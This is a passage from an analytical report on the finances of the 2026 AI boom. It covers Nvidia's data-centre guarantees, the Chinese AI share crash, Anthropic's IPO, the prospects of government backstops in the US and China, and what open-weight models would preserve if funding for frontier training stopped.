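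*Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the companies were also discussing $350 billion of financing for chips. The guarantee Nvidia signed in August is much smaller, capped at $105 billion for the first 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment. *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) describes it as a promise about the value of the data centres. If OpenAI defaults, SB Energy must first try to find another tenant at the same price and then try to sell. Nvidia pays only the remaining shortfall, which OpenAI has agreed to repay. Nvidia's quarterly filing, the better authority on what Nvidia has promised, instead describes the guarantee as covering defined portions of the rent and power payments. In both accounts, Nvidia pays only if its customer defaults. In return for the guarantee, the site will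 use Nvidia's equipment almost exclusively.

The guarantee is less dangerous than its size suggests. It takes effect in parts as the campus opens in nine phases, starting in Nvidia's 2029 financial year, which begins early in 2028. Nvidia expects the amount to fall over each lease, and the guarantee ends early if OpenAI obtains a satisfactory credit rating. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026) gives $118 billion as the maximum for all of Nvidia's guarantees. Nvidia made about that much net profit in the six months to July, so it could pay the whole sum in a good year.

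Nvidia would most likely have to honor its guarantee after demand for AI had fallen, because that is when OpenAI is most likely to default. SB Energy would then struggle to find another tenant, OpenAI could hardly repay Nvidia, and Nvidia would be selling fewer chips. Bankers call this wrong-way risk, because the guarantee would cost Nvidia the most when it was least able to pay.

Nvidia has similar arrangements with smaller cloud companies that buy its equipment and rent it out. It has committed to buy up to $36 billion of computing services from these "AI clouds". The commitment shrinks as other customers take up the capacity, so Nvidia pays the most when nobody else wants it. Its reported profits also depend on the stock market. In the first half of its financial year, they included $12.5 billion of paper gains on shares in listed companies, and a fall in AI shares would turn some of those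 gains into losses.

*The AI Financial Fault Line* (Cytera, 2026) quotes The Economist's description of Nvidia as the "central bank of AI". In good times Nvidia does resemble one, because it makes credit available to companies that might not get it otherwise. The comparison fits less well in a crisis, when a central bank can create money to lend after everybody else has stopped, while Nvidia has only what its customers have paid it and what it can borrow.

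Cytera gives another example in which the customer benefits. Marvell, which designs chips for Google, sold Google the right to buy up to $12.2 billion of its shares, and most of that right takes effect only as Google buys more chips. This gives Google a reason to keep buying chips beyond demand from its own users. Cytera doesn't think these deals are accounting tricks, and notes that guarantees can help sound projects find lenders. But he worries that investors may be unable to tell how much chip demand comes from independent customers.

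Vendor financing makes small failures less common but large ones worse. In ordinary times, a supplier's guarantee reassures lenders, so one customer's trouble need not spread. In a general slump, the guarantee passes customers' losses to the supplier, whose shares many pension funds own. In the invented example, vendor financing would lower the 12.2% but make the shock more severe. An investor who looks only at past defaults would notice the drop in small failures long before the danger of larger losses.

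### The same chips and the same forecasts

Competing funders still buy the same machines. Nvidia announced in November that its data-centre sales were $107.6 billion in the quarter to October. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the filing, divides them into $60.1 billion from the largest cloud companies and $47.5 billion from AI clouds, industry and other businesses. Sales to the smaller buyers nearly tripled in a year, while sales to the largest grew by about 70%. The customer base is broadening to some extent, but the smaller buyers include AI clouds that Nvidia supports with its own promises, so some of that breadth would disappear if Nvidia withdrew its support.

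A fault in Nvidia's chips, or a disaster at one of the outside factories that make them, would affect nearly all of AI's funders at once. It would probably not cause a winter, because funders could keep their money and spend it when the chips arrived. Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion in October after late deliveries, which was a small example of this. A loss of faith among the buyers would do more lasting damage, and it would spread to their suppliers. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers, mostly for memory and manufacturing, rose from $119 billion in April to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, puts its total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion.

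Long contracts make it harder for companies to cut AI spending quickly. A company that has signed a twenty-year lease or ordered memory chips for 2028 can't just stop paying if its managers change their minds, although some of Nvidia's supply agreements let Nvidia cancel or reschedule orders. The SRC could cut its grants to Edinburgh far more easily. But contracts protect AI funding only while the companies that signed them can pay, and a bankruptcy ends many contracts at once.

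Funders with no obligations to one another can still pull out at the same time if they are watching the same evidence. In June 2026 two Chinese fund managers warned that the worldwide rise in AI shares had become a bubble, as TechCentral.ie's *Chinese hedge funds warn of 'super bubble' in the AI sector* (2026) reports. One of them, Banxia in Shanghai, thought the events that would burst it had already happened, and mentioned slowing revenue growth at Anthropic. It was treating the sales of one Californian company as evidence about the whole boom. Fortune (2026) reported in the same week that the Nasdaq, the American stock index with the most technology companies, was heading for its worst week in more than a year. SpaceX, which owns an AI business, had just made what was then the largest share offering ever, and its shares and newly issued bonds were both falling.

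News from China can also affect American share prices. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that had apparently cost little to train, and investors wondered whether developers needed so many chips. Nvidia lost about $600 billion of market value in a day, and later recovered it. Despite the rivalry between their governments, shareholders in the two countries evidently share some beliefs about how much computing AI needs and how much it can earn.

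### China's market fall

The crash in Chinese AI shares in the second half of 2026 tested how closely the two countries' investors are linked. The STAR 50, an index of leading technology companies listed in Shanghai, fell by 40% in less than four months and lost about $480 billion in market value, according to a Reuters analysis in The Straits Times, *In China, the AI bubble has already burst* (2026). *Why China's AI bubble is bursting* (D'Silva and Schwartz, 2026) takes these numbers from Reuters, so it does not confirm them independently. The fall in market value meant that investors had become less willing to pay high prices for the same shares, not that they had withdrawn $480 billion from AI research.

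According to Caixin's *Global Tech Rout Erases Gains in China’s AI Stocks, Jolts Mutual Funds* (2026), the index dropped 30% from its early-July peak by the end of that month, during a worldwide sell-off in technology shares. Shares fell in China and elsewhere because of growing concern about whether companies could sustain heavy spending on AI infrastructure. The index lost about another 14% over the next three months, while American shares recovered and the Nasdaq reached a record high in early October. When Reuters published its analysis near the end of October, the Nasdaq was only 6% below that record.

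High valuations are part of the explanation. At its height the STAR 50 traded at nearly 250 times its companies' profits over the previous year, and even after the crash it traded at about 100 times, compared with 30 for the hundred largest companies on the Nasdaq. A 40% fall in price alone would have lowered the ratio only to about 150, so the companies' profits probably rose in the meantime, unless valuations peaked well before prices did or the index changed its members. If profits did rise, investors were leaving businesses that were growing, so the market can collapse without AI failing.

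Traders also mentioned problems specific to Chinese shares, including tax bills and the threat that the United States or other countries would ban Chinese equipment from their data centres. Shares in Zhongji Innolight and Eoptolink, which make optical parts for data centres, fell by about 60%, partly because Washington was moving towards such a ban. In this respect, rivalry between the two countries makes their markets more independent, because a measure that hurts one side's companies can help the other's. A ban on Chinese suppliers, for example, may help their American competitors.

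The Chinese and American markets also had different investors. Small investors dominate trading in mainland China, where rules limit how much of their savings people can move abroad, so relatively few of those who sold in Shanghai would have had American shares to sell as well. Many had bought because they took investment by state-backed funds as a sign of official approval. Small investors ordered 8,000 times the shares on offer to them in Unitree, a robot maker with state-backed shareholders, which then lost half its value between August and late October. According to D'Silva, its profits had fallen 17% as its research costs doubled. A state-owned firm bought shares to support the market, but this did not stop the decline.

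Schwartz, summarising the Financial Times, explains that Western companies mostly charge for access to their models, while Chinese laboratories are more willing to give a model away and charge for the computing power to run it. The resulting price competition makes it harder for anyone to earn enough to pay for better models. It hurt Chinese companies first and helped cause the Chinese fall, but it could easily spread to American developers, who face the same cheap rivals.

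### What the fall did to fundraising

Before the crash, share sales had become an important source of money for Chinese AI. *If China AI Is So Great, Why Aren't Its Tech Stocks?* (Ren, March 2026) reported that a flurry of AI listings had helped Hong Kong become the top international market for raising money from shares. Foreigners had joined in, some because they feared an American bubble and wanted to spread their risk (Reuters, *Chinese AI Attracts Investors Fearing Wall Street Bubble*, 2025). They were right that the two markets could move apart, but the Chinese one fell further.

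A company whose share price has halved keeps the money it has already raised, but must sell twice as many new shares to raise the same sum as before the fall. Falling share prices also hurt unlisted start-ups, because venture funds usually recover their money when a company lists. Without that prospect, the funds have less to invest and less reason to invest it. Hong Hao, chief investment officer of Lotus Asset Management in Hong Kong, told Reuters that the fall would "put a stop" to many companies' plans to list.

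His remark was a forecast, and it is weak evidence about the laboratories that build frontier models. The companies whose losses Reuters describes make robots, chips and optical parts. Alibaba pays for its models out of its shopping and cloud businesses, and DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, so a fall in the STAR 50 affects them only indirectly. By October some professional investors were already looking for bargains, and Goldman Sachs was recommending dozens of Chinese AI shares. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Has China’s AI bubble burst?* (2026) did not think the downturn would necessarily harm China's wider AI ambitions. The downturn has probably delayed some listings and made investors choosier, but those effects fall far short of an AI winter.

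### Anthropic's share offering

American investors had a chance to show doubts of their own in November, a few weeks after the worst headlines from China and Alphabet's bad week. On 19 November Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each in the largest initial public offering on record. The shares closed 17% higher on the first day, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. Thomas Terrats reported in Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026) that they fell below the offer price within a week. By 4 December they were about 45% above it.

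The offering succeeded for reasons that the Chinese crash did not change, some of which had also held up the Nasdaq. Strong demand for computing had filled the cloud companies' order books, Nvidia's revenue had doubled in a year, and Anthropic sells access to its models while many Chinese rivals give theirs away. Few other American companies that mainly build frontier models are publicly traded, so some investors may also have paid extra for Anthropic's shares.

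The shares Anthropic sold were worth only about 5% of the company at the first day's closing price, so the offering is better evidence about the keenest buyers than about how much investors as a whole would put into AI. The share price went from below the offer price to 45% above it in about two weeks, which suggests that buyers had no settled idea of what the company was worth. The largest share offering in history raised only about as much as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spend on capital projects in five weeks, so public shareholders could not replace the cloud companies if those companies lost confidence.

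The events of 2026 are fairly good evidence that American and Chinese funders are partly independent. If one shock had driven both groups, a 40% fall in Shanghai should have come with a fall of much more than 6% in New York, and Anthropic would have struggled to sell $81 billion of shares a month later. The same events suggest that funders within one country are much less independent of each other. AI companies made up 42% of the Chinese market's value, and small investors, mutual funds and foreign holders lost money on them at the same time, even though these investors had bought for different reasons.

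The Chinese crash mostly tested whether a local fall in prices would spread abroad, because its later stages had largely local causes. Disappointing demand for AI itself would be a different kind of shock, because it would be bad news for cloud companies, lenders and shareholders in both countries. A mild example came in July, when worry about infrastructure spending hurt technology shares around the world before American ones recovered. Private investment in American AI is so much larger than in Chinese AI that it could sustain the field through a Chinese slump, whereas private Chinese money could not make up for an American one. Fund managers in Shanghai were also watching Anthropic's revenue, so they would probably pull back soon after an American slump began.

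## Whether governments would replace private money

If private investors in the United States and China cut AI funding at the same time, only governments would have enough money to make much difference. Many people assume that Washington and Beijing would step in, because neither would let its AI industry decline while the other kept building. On this view, national security creates a funding floor, a level below which AI spending would not fall.

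If private investment collapsed, governments would almost certainly keep funding some AI research. ARPA did so through both of the AI winters described in popular histories, and no large government is likely to stop altogether now. But a few billion dollars a year, enough to keep university groups and military laboratories at work, would not pay for another generation of frontier models.

### What Washington spends now

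The federal government has paid for very little of the present boom. Stanford HAI counted $20.4 billion in public AI contracts and grants over the twelve years to 2024, or about $1.7 billion a year. Classified contracts don't appear in public records, so the true figure is higher, but it would have to be many times higher to make the government a major funder. The Pentagon's 2025 contracts with Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI were worth up to $200 million each. At their maximum, the four together would pay for less than four days of OpenAI's spending in the third quarter of 2026.

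People who expect the government to step in usually have something much larger in mind, such as the Manhattan Project or Apollo. Each cost about 0.4% of American GDP in its most expensive year, which today would be about $125 billion. The table compares such programmes with American investment in data centres in 2026, which Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* puts at about $800 billion.

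| Government spending in one year | Amount | Share of American data-centre investment in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The four Pentagon contracts, at their maximum | $0.8 billion | 0.1% |
| Public AI contracts and grants, average for 2013–2024 | $1.7 billion | 0.2% |
| A tenth of the defence budget | About $100 billion | 13% |
| A programme as large as Apollo at its peak | About $125 billion | 16% |
| The whole defence budget | About $1 trillion | 125% |

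An Apollo-sized programme would replace about a sixth of current spending on data centres. It would equal about 44% of private investment in American AI companies in 2025, a separate and smaller total. If that programme were the only funding left, data-centre spending would fall by more than four-fifths, well beyond the halving that Grunewald used to define an AI winter.

The comparison is a little unfair, because a government that wanted only frontier models would not have to replace all private spending. Many of the new data centres will run models for customers rather than train them. OpenAI spent roughly $21 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $84 billion a year at that rate, so $125 billion could more than cover a company of its size. But if OpenAI's spending grew as fast as capital spending at the four largest cloud companies, which rose by 84% in a year, it would pass $125 billion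 within eight months.

A crash would make computing cheaper, which would help a government that was still buying. Bankrupt owners would rent out their data centres at whatever price they could get, and a modest public budget might buy a lot of computing for two or three years. After that the chips would be old, and few companies would be building replacements.

Governments can also support spending without doing it themselves. When Washington guarantees a loan, the federal budget records only the expected loss. If it expected to lose 10% on a set of data-centre loans, $25 billion of public money could support $250 billion of borrowing. Even that would cover less than a third of the more than $820 billion in leases that the six largest American cloud companies have signed for data centres not yet in use, according to Moody's figures summarised in Caixin (2026).

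Early in 2026 the Energy Department reported almost $290 billion of unused lending authority. A few months earlier it had lent $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island that will supply Microsoft. Its loans are for energy projects, so they can help power a data centre but not buy its chips. Loan guarantees for chips would probably need a new law. They would also need willing borrowers, and a company with half-empty data centres has no reason to build another, however cheap the loan.

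### The argument over a federal backstop

Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, started the public argument about such guarantees on 5 November 2025, when she suggested at a Wall Street Journal conference that the government could "backstop the guarantee that allows the financing to happen" (quoted in Tangermann, *Trump Admin Says It's Not Bailing Out the AI Industry*). A backstop is a promise to cover losses if the borrower cannot pay. By then, OpenAI had committed to about $1.4 trillion of computing over eight years, many times its revenue.

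Friar soon wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop. Wheeler (2025), in *OpenAI Floats Federal Support for AI Infrastructure*, compares her two statements. The revised one dropped the guarantee but still gave government a role in building industrial capacity. David Sacks replied for the White House that there would be no federal bailout for AI and that if one company failed, others would take its place. Unnamed officials quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025) added that the idea was not under consideration.

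Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, did not believe them. In her letter to Sacks, which accompanies the committee's *Warren Presses Trump Administration on Plans to Prop Up OpenAI* (2025), she pointed out that OpenAI had been publicly pressing for wider tax incentives and loan guarantees. Later that month Sacks wrote that a reversal in AI investment would risk a recession, and that the country "can't afford to go backwards". Campaigners still quote the remark, for example in The People United's *No Bailouts for the AI Billionaires*.

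A promise not to rescue an industry is weak evidence about what a government will do in a crash. During a boom the promise is easy to make and discourages reckless lending, but it becomes very hard to keep once a crash threatens banks and jobs. In September 2008 the American authorities let the investment bank Lehman Brothers fail, and the next day they agreed to lend $85 billion to the insurer AIG. Much of that money went to AIG's creditors. A rescue of the companies that lend to data centres could likewise save the lenders without funding any model training.

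By 2026 the administration was talking less about refusing a bailout and more about why nobody would need one. In October, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent played down any "systemic" risk from the AI boom (Ruberry, 2026, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears*). On 2 November, after a sharp fall in technology shares, Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett said that the industry had plenty of cash. According to ifeng's *纳指跌至7月低点，白宫称AI不缺钱* (2026) ("Nasdaq falls to July low, White House says AI is not short of money"), he accepted that some companies might have too much debt, but thought that richer ones were waiting to take over any that got into trouble. He saw no risk of a wholesale sell-off.

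Two weeks later the Nasdaq fell 10% in a week, its steepest weekly fall since 2020, and its companies lost more than $4 trillion in market value. Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, attributes the fall partly to a crisis at Nvidia, whose chief executive resigned and then returned, and partly to high interest rates and doubts about how the industry pays for its growth.

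Hassett's remedy, a takeover, suits a single company in trouble. Oracle, which has borrowed heavily to build data centres for OpenAI, is an obvious candidate. In July the rating agency S&P cut the company's credit rating to one step above junk, and a bank has sold part of a loan for one of Oracle's projects at less than 90% of face value. A richer company could well buy Oracle's data centres. But if a shock hit the whole industry, the possible buyers would be losing money too, and most of the large American cloud companies already spend more cash than they generate. A takeover also wouldn't add any new data centres.

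The administration has also considered owning part of the industry. In June Trump said that a government partnership with AI companies "would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). A stake brings a company money only if the government pays for it. In August 2025 the government took about 10% of the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion, using money it had already awarded to Intel as grants. The People United claims that OpenAI has offered the government a multibillion-dollar stake in the company. If the government paid nothing for it, the government would have a reason to protect OpenAI, but OpenAI would gain no cash.

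Some critics think that a rescue has already begun. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026), in *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, use a distinction drawn by the law professor Cheryl Block. Overt bailouts hand over cash or guarantee credit, while covert ones help struggling companies through looser rules, tax relief or protection from competition. They count three recent measures as covert:

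- In the summer the Securities and Exchange Commission exempted some data-centre debt from the rules on packaging loans for sale to investors.
- On 12 November the White House urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents.
- The Senate passed a bill that month to speed up permits and change energy policy in ways that favour data centres. The House had not voted on it when they wrote.

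Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer concede that nothing in the bill makes taxpayers pay for a rescue. These measures make building cheaper and debt easier to sell, which helps while investors are still willing to put money in, but they would not stop spending from falling once investors had lost interest.

An overt rescue would be politically difficult, partly because Democrats will have a new majority in Congress in January 2027. In *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026), Gyauch-Lewis's organisation, the Revolving Door Project, again demanded that they reject public money for the industry under any circumstances. Military contracts are a likelier form of help because they are easier to defend in public. They would probably keep a few companies in business with smaller ambitions, since an army needs reliable systems more than record-breaking models.

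### How China pays for AI

China's government has many more ways to keep AI funded, which is why people often expect its funding to fall less in a downturn. China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* lists investment by large companies, the state budget, state-dominated banks, share markets and state-backed venture funds.

| Channel | Size | What it mostly supports |
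|---|---|---|
| Government venture funds | $912 billion over about a decade | Strategic industries, including AI |
| Third round of the national chip fund | About $47 billion | Chip making |
| Bank of China's support package | 1 trillion yuan over five years | AI, robots and related industries |
| State banks' "token loans" | Several million yuan per borrower | Small AI companies |
| Proposed data-centre plan | About 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years | Data centres |

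The largest total, which covers far more than AI, comes from *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a summary by SCCEI, a Stanford centre that studies the Chinese economy. The token loans, described in Caixin's *Chinese Banks Launch ‘Token Loans’ to Fund AI Firms* (2026), let companies with few buildings or machines borrow against their use of computing. Banks measure that use in tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Each loan is worth well under a million dollars if "several" has its usual meaning. Bloomberg News reported the data-centre plan while it was still in early discussions, so Beijing may change it. Sovereign debt would pay for most of the plan.

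Some Chinese cities also subsidise computing directly, by giving small companies vouchers to rent it, as Tom's Hardware reports.

Companies still build most of China's AI infrastructure. Endeavour Tian and Logan Wright of Rhodium Group surveyed 13 large Chinese firms and expect them to spend 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) on it in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025 and 15–20% of the American level. The state owns three of the thirteen, the telecoms operators, so some of this is already, loosely speaking, public money. But Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu answer to shareholders and face much the same financial pressure as American cloud companies. Their combined free cash flow was 170 billion yuan in 2025 and minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. Their older businesses depend on Chinese households, whose spending is growing more slowly.

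American companies have filled the gap mainly by selling bonds. Five of them raised a net $163 billion from debt in the first half of 2026, compared with $90 billion in all of 2025. Chinese companies rely on bank loans and share sales. The Chinese state controls the big banks and could tell them to keep lending, a power Washington lacks. It has much less control over the share market. Tian and Wright warn that continued expansion depends on that market, and their warning looks important after this year's fall in Chinese AI shares.

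The labs that build frontier models are the financially weakest part of China's AI industry. All of China's AI models together earn about $10.7 billion a year, roughly a tenth of the combined total that OpenAI and Anthropic report (Stan, 2026, *China's AI financing gap*). Chinese AI start-ups raised $16.2 billion in the first quarter of 2026, while OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI raised about $172 billion, according to The Bamboo Works' *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*.

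Tian and Wright expect that even a more aggressive state effort would go to chips and not to these laboratories. *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, from MERICS, a German institute that studies China, also finds that state support is heaviest in chip making. But state investors have led some large funding rounds, according to ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, and Global Neighbours lists state-backed funds among DeepSeek's potential investors. Still, DeepSeek's founder has said, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models." This suggests that Beijing does not guarantee funding for frontier training, since DeepSeek is one of China's most celebrated companies and would be an obvious recipient.

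China has also seen, on a small scale, what happens when private investors leave. Rhodium Group's *The Mountain is High, the Lead Investor is Far Away* (2024) describes a collapse in private venture capital after 2021. State-linked investors supplied 78% of the money in Chinese venture and private equity funds in 2023, but they only partly made up for the lost private money. They had also become more averse to risk, which made them less suited to funding unproven models.

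### Could China build through a downturn?

Cytera, writing for the Washington think tank CEPA, and Chatham House nevertheless both think China could do better than the West in a long slump. Western investors would want companies to cut their losses at once. The Chinese state could refinance weak projects, buy from domestic suppliers and keep strategic companies in business, so Chinese engineers would keep learning while their competitors paused. Chatham House adds that American companies would have to raise their prices, which would leave the market in poorer countries to cheap Chinese models.

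The history of other industries gives this some support, as ChinaTalk points out that Beijing has used state capital before to build up solar panels and electric vehicles. Chatham House attributed the risk of a crash partly to a plateau in what language models could do, but models kept improving through 2026, and the worries of that autumn were mostly about debt and interest rates. Chatham House's claim that China is better insulated also looks weaker now that Chinese AI shares have fallen first and furthest, although the argument was always more about state spending than share prices.

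The state's finances are less secure than the argument implies. Government venture funds draw partly on land sales, and local governments' income from these has roughly halved since the property market turned down in 2021. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, notes that total investment in China is falling even as AI spending rises. State banks can keep refinancing bad loans for a long time, but they lose a little each time. Rhodium Group's *China’s Financial and Fiscal Decay* (2026) traces how state firms and local governments' borrowing companies press banks for ever cheaper loans. Bank profits are the main source of new capital for lending, so money that keeps an idle data centre open leaves banks with less to lend to a better one.

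In 2025 only about 30% of China's AI computing capacity was in use, according to a state-linked estimate reported by Asia Financial. Local subsidies may have covered up to 30% of chip costs at one project, and some contractors entered the business mainly to collect them. Cytera accepts that China may waste more capital than the United States but thinks that what China learns may be worth the waste. This argument is more convincing for chip factories, where engineers improve by making chips, than for underused data centers filled with chips that others designed.

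China also cannot buy the chips it most wants, however much it spends. Practitioners quoted in Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* consider Huawei's AI chips about two generations behind the best, so frontier training still depends largely on foreign hardware that Chinese companies access through partners abroad. In November Washington moved to stop them from renting it. Wright thinks finance will probably matter more than chips in the long run, but a state that doubled its budget without getting more advanced chips would mostly buy more of the slower ones.

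A Western crash might loosen that limit, because Nvidia would have unsold chips and a strong reason to lobby for permission to sell them to China. Chatham House expects Washington to tighten controls instead, to hold back a rival that was catching up. Whether controls loosened or tightened would affect Chinese frontier training more than any of the state funds in the table.

Relative to the size of its AI industry, the minimum investment that China's government might sustain is clearly higher than America's. The proposed data-centre plan would spend 400 billion yuan ($59 billion) a year, about 43% of what the firms in Tian and Wright's survey expect to spend in 2026. The same sum is about 7% of American data-centre investment. But American investment would have to fall by more than four-fifths to reach China's present level, so China could overtake America by building steadily only if the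 American slump were very deep and long.

Washington might not wait for that. If China kept building while American companies cut back, the security argument for public money would become much stronger, and Congress might pay for things it now refuses to fund. An obvious Chinese drive for the most capable model could frighten American politicians as the Soviet bomb once did, but more data centres running year-old or two-year-old models for factories and hospitals probably would not.

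## What open-weight models preserve if funding stops

One argument against another AI winter is that nobody can withdraw a model once its developer has published the weights, so AI would carry on even if investors left and governments replaced only part of their money. This is only partly true. Published weights can preserve what people can already do with existing models for years at little cost, but they do much less to sustain the development of new capabilities, which comes mostly from training new models.

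Edinburgh had only a small stock of AI work in 1973, and most of it was in one place. The robot Freddy II could assemble a toy only with researchers present who understood its programs, so nobody elsewhere could keep using it when the project ended in 1976. The department's ideas spread more easily, because people took them to new jobs or built them into programming languages. An open-weight model is a set of files, and copies of the popular ones are stored on machines all over the world. According to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), developers had put more than 100,000 adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face by March. They could keep using them even if Alibaba closed its AI laboratory.

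The skill of making a new frontier model is more like Edinburgh's robotics, because only a few groups with access to the right machines have it. According to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, few developers of open-weight models also publish their training data and code, so someone who downloads Qwen gets the finished model without the means to make it again.

### How much capability is already public

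The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, which customers can use only through the developer's own service. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, the leading open models trailed by an average of four months between January and May 2026. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The best score has been rising by 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points would take nearly seven months, so four months may slightly understate the gap.

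Tests of particular skills also give longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October the Chinese model GLM-5.3 did about as well at cybersecurity as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier, and that open models were about seven months behind at reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly from photographs. In August, Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported that the British government's AI safety institute had put the lag in cybersecurity at four to seven months.

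Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects AI, suspects that at least one widely used combined score overstates how good open models are. He thinks the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, leaving open models in "perpetual catch-up", though he expects open models to stay close in coding. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) is more positive about open models. It claims that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, the model that shook the stock market in January 2025, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that have made Anthropic rich. If this is right, publicly available models became much more useful in the middle of 2026.

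If funding ended now, people with suitable machines could keep using models roughly as good as those the leading companies were selling between May and August. Few people have the hardware for the largest models, though a company or university with a rack of specialised chips could run them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would fill the memory of about a hundred good consumer graphics cards. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that open models small enough for one such card were a year or less behind the frontier, so a household could keep AI roughly as good as last year's.

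### What a new frontier model costs

Epoch AI estimates that training costs are rising about 3.5-fold a year. Developers rarely publish the cost of a single model, but Sam Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. At Epoch's rate, three years of growth would bring that to a little over $4 billion for a model released in 2026. This is only an extrapolation, but it is plausible for a company with Anthropic's budget. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. The quarterly figure also includes experiments and the cost of serving customers.

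Catching up takes much less computation than leading. On Epoch's index, Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5 scored 148 in January 2026, two points below OpenAI's GPT-5, released the previous August. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about eleven times as much computation to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.5, though its figure for GPT-5 is speculative.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how a laboratory with a tenth of its rivals' computing power might keep up. It could invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the output of the leaders' models. Copying can be quick. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's model for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, using limited public information. But copying mainly helps a laboratory catch up, and only invention could take it past the frontier.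 Epoch doubts that poorer laboratories invent faster, partly because testing new methods takes so much computing power. Much of the progress in open models therefore depends on others funding closed ones.

### If nobody paid to train another one

If every funder stopped paying for new frontier models tomorrow, the chips, data centres and published weights would still exist, and people could still spend money on AI in any other way. They could use the weights in four main ways. The costs below are rough orders of magnitude.

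| Use | What it involves | Cost | Who could pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | Using a model as it is | Well under a cent a question for small models; a rack of chips for the largest | Almost anyone |
| Adapting | Training a model a little further on new examples | Hundreds or thousands of dollars for small models, far more for the largest | Companies, universities, hobbyists |
| Distilling | Training a small model on a larger one's answers | Thousands of dollars for the answers, plus the training | Universities, start-ups |
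| Combining | Merging related models, or making several check one another | Almost nothing to merge; several times the running cost to use together | Anyone who can run them |

Companies would probably keep running AI models on a very large scale, because most of the expense comes before a data centre opens. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. An owner who no longer expected to recover the $38 billion would still keep it open if customers paid more than $0.9 billion a year.

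There would still be plenty of machines to run the models. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* includes an estimate that the memory chips shipped by the end of 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million frontier-model agents at once. In the most generous case reported by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, they could run nearly 2 billion agents using cheap models. In a crash, buyers would cancel some chip orders, so the real numbers would be lower, but still large until the machines wore out.

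People keep finding new things a model can do, even though running it doesn't improve it. In October, Epoch's researchers used GLM-5.3 to build working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, starting from security fixes that its makers had published but not yet sent to users. Each attack cost about $1,000. Anyone with a copy of the model could have done this without further training, and a collapse in funding would not take that ability away.

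Adapting a model usually improves it at one kind of work, such as drafting contracts in Portuguese, and can teach it some of what has happened since its training ended. Occasionally the gains are much larger. DeepSeek made R1 by giving its existing model V3 a long course of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It put the cost of this extra stage at $294,000, on top of about $6 million for V3. R1 was among the world's best models at mathematics. The figures exclude the experiments that led to these models, and OpenAI had already shown with its o1 model that the approach worked. Still, an inexpensive change to an existing model can sometimes improve it greatly, so some progress would continue after frontier training stopped.

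Distilling mostly moves capability into smaller and cheaper models. Epoch notes that about 4 billion tokens of R1's output are enough to distill it, which would cost $8,000 at an illustrative price of $2 per million. In one set of results, R1, which uses about 37 billion parameters per token, solved 79.8% of the problems from a hard mathematics contest. A distilled model with 14 billion parameters solved 69.7%, and one with 1.5 billion solved 28.9%. Epoch guesses that distillation gives poorer laboratories several times more capability for their computing power, but it calls the evidence patchy and warns that distilled models may do worse outside the benchmarks.

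Distilling closed models could also keep improving open ones for a while. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Bulletin* (2026) reported a "high likelihood" that DeepSeek's V4, which had not yet been released, had learned from American models in the same way. If closed companies stopped training new models but kept selling access to their existing ones, open developers could close much of the remaining gap, after which they would have no new closed models to learn from. If the closed companies went bankrupt, whoever took over their weights might sell, delete or publish them.

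Combining models adds the least. Averaging the weights of two models works well only if both descend from the same parent model, and it mainly combines skills they already had. Having several models check one another's output reduces mistakes but multiplies the running cost.

### Whether the stock could produce a flow

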